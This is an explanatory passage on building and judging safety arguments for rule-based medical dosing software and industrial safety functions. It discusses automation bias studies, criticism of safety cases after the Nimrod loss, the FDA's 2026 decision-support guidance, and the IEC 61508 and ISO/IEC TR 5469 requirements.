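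The approach replaces a premise of the safety argument with one that is easier to check. With 500 drugs there are 124,750 pairs, and a system with a separate rule for each dangerous pair is safe only if its developers considered every pair. A general rule instead needs an accurate list of side effects for each of the 500 drugs. But one omission from a drug's list removes the protection from every pair that depends on it. If the safety rules share an inference engine and patient data with the treatment rules, a fault in either shared part can also make both sets of rules fail. A broad set of safety rules is harder to verify over all inputs than the simple checker's 48 limits, so it is better to use both, with the checker outside the expert system.

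### Restricting use and relying on physicians

Developers can also strengthen the argument by claiming less. The earlier sample contained only about three dialysis patients, which left their failure rate almost unknown. If the developers exclude these patients, they lose three tests out of 2,995 and remove the group they know least about. The program must enforce the exclusion, because a sentence in the manual will not stop a nurse from entering a dialysis patient. Excluded patients still need doses, so the hospital must also consider whether the alternative is any safer.

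Human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices including some software, calls this tendency automation bias in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. FDA adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent.

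Experiments support this concern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases. Correct alerts helped the students catch prescribing errors, but when the software failed to flag an error, the share who missed it was 25 to 33 percentage points higher than without software. More than half also followed false alerts. Students may rely on software more than experienced physicians do, but Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found the effect across several kinds of decision support in their review, *Automation bias*. They pooled the comparable studies and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

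A safety argument can count physicians as a safeguard only for the overdoses they catch while using the system. The developers could measure the share caught by planting overdoses in simulated sessions. If physicians caught 60 per cent, the overdose rate would fall from one in 1,000 displayed to one in 2,500 reaching patients. That estimate would be optimistic for overdoses caused by a wrong record, because the physician reads the same record. Physicians who know about the dose-limit checker may also review less carefully.

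### Do structured arguments improve judgement?

Supporters of structured arguments say these arguments expose assumptions to criticism. In the example, writing out the four premises showed that wrong patient data could use up the whole allowance, which a report of 2,995 passed tests would not have shown. But Robertson observed that even a correct formal safety argument can fail to convince if people cannot inspect it.

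Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that asking people to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that it is. A hazard analyst should instead be trying to show how it could cause harm. The usual example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. A neat diagram can make this worse because it doesn't show readers which premises were forgotten.

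Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and proposed shorter "risk cases" that the people operating the equipment could understand. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Neither side has much controlled evidence. Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not that the same organisations would have done better with another method.

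Which side is right depends largely on who looks for defeaters and what they gain by finding them. Leveson's objection applies in full if the dosing adviser's developers write the argument and also decide when it is finished, but it is much weaker if a separate team is assigned to find flaws in the argument and can delay the release.

### What the FDA asks of medical rule bases

The guidance that FDA issued on 29 January 2026 applies to decision support for health professionals. Software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

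1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently.

The criteria do not depend on whether the program uses rules or a learned model. A small change in purpose can therefore put the same rule base in a different category.

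| Software function | Status under the guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a physician about a known interaction between two drugs | Not a device, if criterion 4 is met | Listed as an example of decision support |
| Lists guideline treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches them | Not a device | The physician can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic because only one option is appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, if the other criteria are met | Exception for a single appropriate option |
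| Indicates an antidote for suspected poisoning by the heart drug digoxin | Device | Specific, urgent treatment advice |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to use | Device | Not for a professional, and urgent |

The dosing adviser's status is therefore uncertain. It probably fails criterion 3 if it gives one dose where several would be appropriate, and criterion 4 if physicians use it for a severe infection that cannot wait. MYCIN, if used for suspected meningitis, would have the same problem with urgency.

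The guidance sets no failure rate, coverage level or number of tests for software that meets the criteria. To satisfy criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they validated the system, what data they used, what clinical studies found and which groups of patients remain untested. The program should also alert the user to missing or unexpected inputs. Some developers may need usability tests to show that physicians can review the advice in practice. A large data set does not make up for poor disclosure. In one of the guidance's examples, mammography software trained on 100,000 cases still counts as a device because, among other gaps, physicians cannot tell whether its results apply to their patients.

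The guidance does not specify the test evidence needed for software that is a device. In its 2023 guidance on premarket submissions for device software, the FDA asks for system-level test protocols with expected and observed results, and for more detailed unit and integration test records where a failure could cause serious harm. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, although the text of 29 January still lists that document among existing policies. Whether or not their software is a device, developers have to justify a figure such as one in 10,000 themselves.

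### What IEC 61508 asks of industrial rule bases

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and software systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor. Standards for railways, machinery and process plants derive from it, while medical software mostly follows its own standards. The second edition (IEC, 2010) is still in force. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 allows between one failure in ten demands and one in 100, and SIL 4 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A checker that had to stop nine in ten of the overdoses the adviser recommended would be at the bottom of this scale.

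*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them, though a hazard analysis must still confirm this. The experiments on prescribing give reason to check whether people actually override the system as well as whether they can.

Commentators disagree about whether the 2010 edition discourages rule-based systems in safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as not recommending artificial intelligence at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. *AI at work* (2021) describes the entry more narrowly, as concerning AI used for error correction, and reports that it is neutral at SIL 1. On the narrower reading, the entry does not cover a fixed rule base that shuts down a reactor, but developers of such a system would be wise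 to settle the question with their assessor before starting.

The edition's test requirements also fit rule bases awkwardly. It highly recommends that tests execute every statement of the code from SIL 2 upwards and every branch from SIL 3. At SIL 4 it adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition can change a decision by itself. These targets concern program code, such as the inference engine's, so developers have to apply equivalent measures to the rules. The standard also allows for statistical evidence. BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7:2000* (2000), an earlier edition of its overview of techniques, has an annex of formulae for statistical testing of existing software.

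Voting on the software part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The new text adds requirements for regression testing, which matter for rule bases that people edit every month, and an annex of guidance on data-driven systems. According to IEC's list of changes, the part on general requirements introduces levels of independence for the people who carry out safety assurance, which partly meets Leveson's objection.

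The third edition also covers AI directly, using classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Class I is for technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. A rule base that people write, inspect and keep fixed seems to belong there, although an assessor would have to agree. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the general part directly to class I, and to class II together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft scope for the software part also mentions class III, so developers should check the published wording.

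The ISO/IEC technical report separately grades how a system uses AI, which helps to classify newer versions of the dosing adviser. If a language model reads the notes and the system then acts automatically within a safety function, the use is at level A1. If a model only helps to write the rules during development, the use is at level B1 or B2, depending on whether the finished function can make decisions automatically. The technical report also covers conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI. The dose-limit checker has this role for the adviser.

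The report offers guidance and sets no pass mark for tests. Its planned successor will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* includes the same use of conventional safety functions in its scope. ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, the part with worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to its project record.
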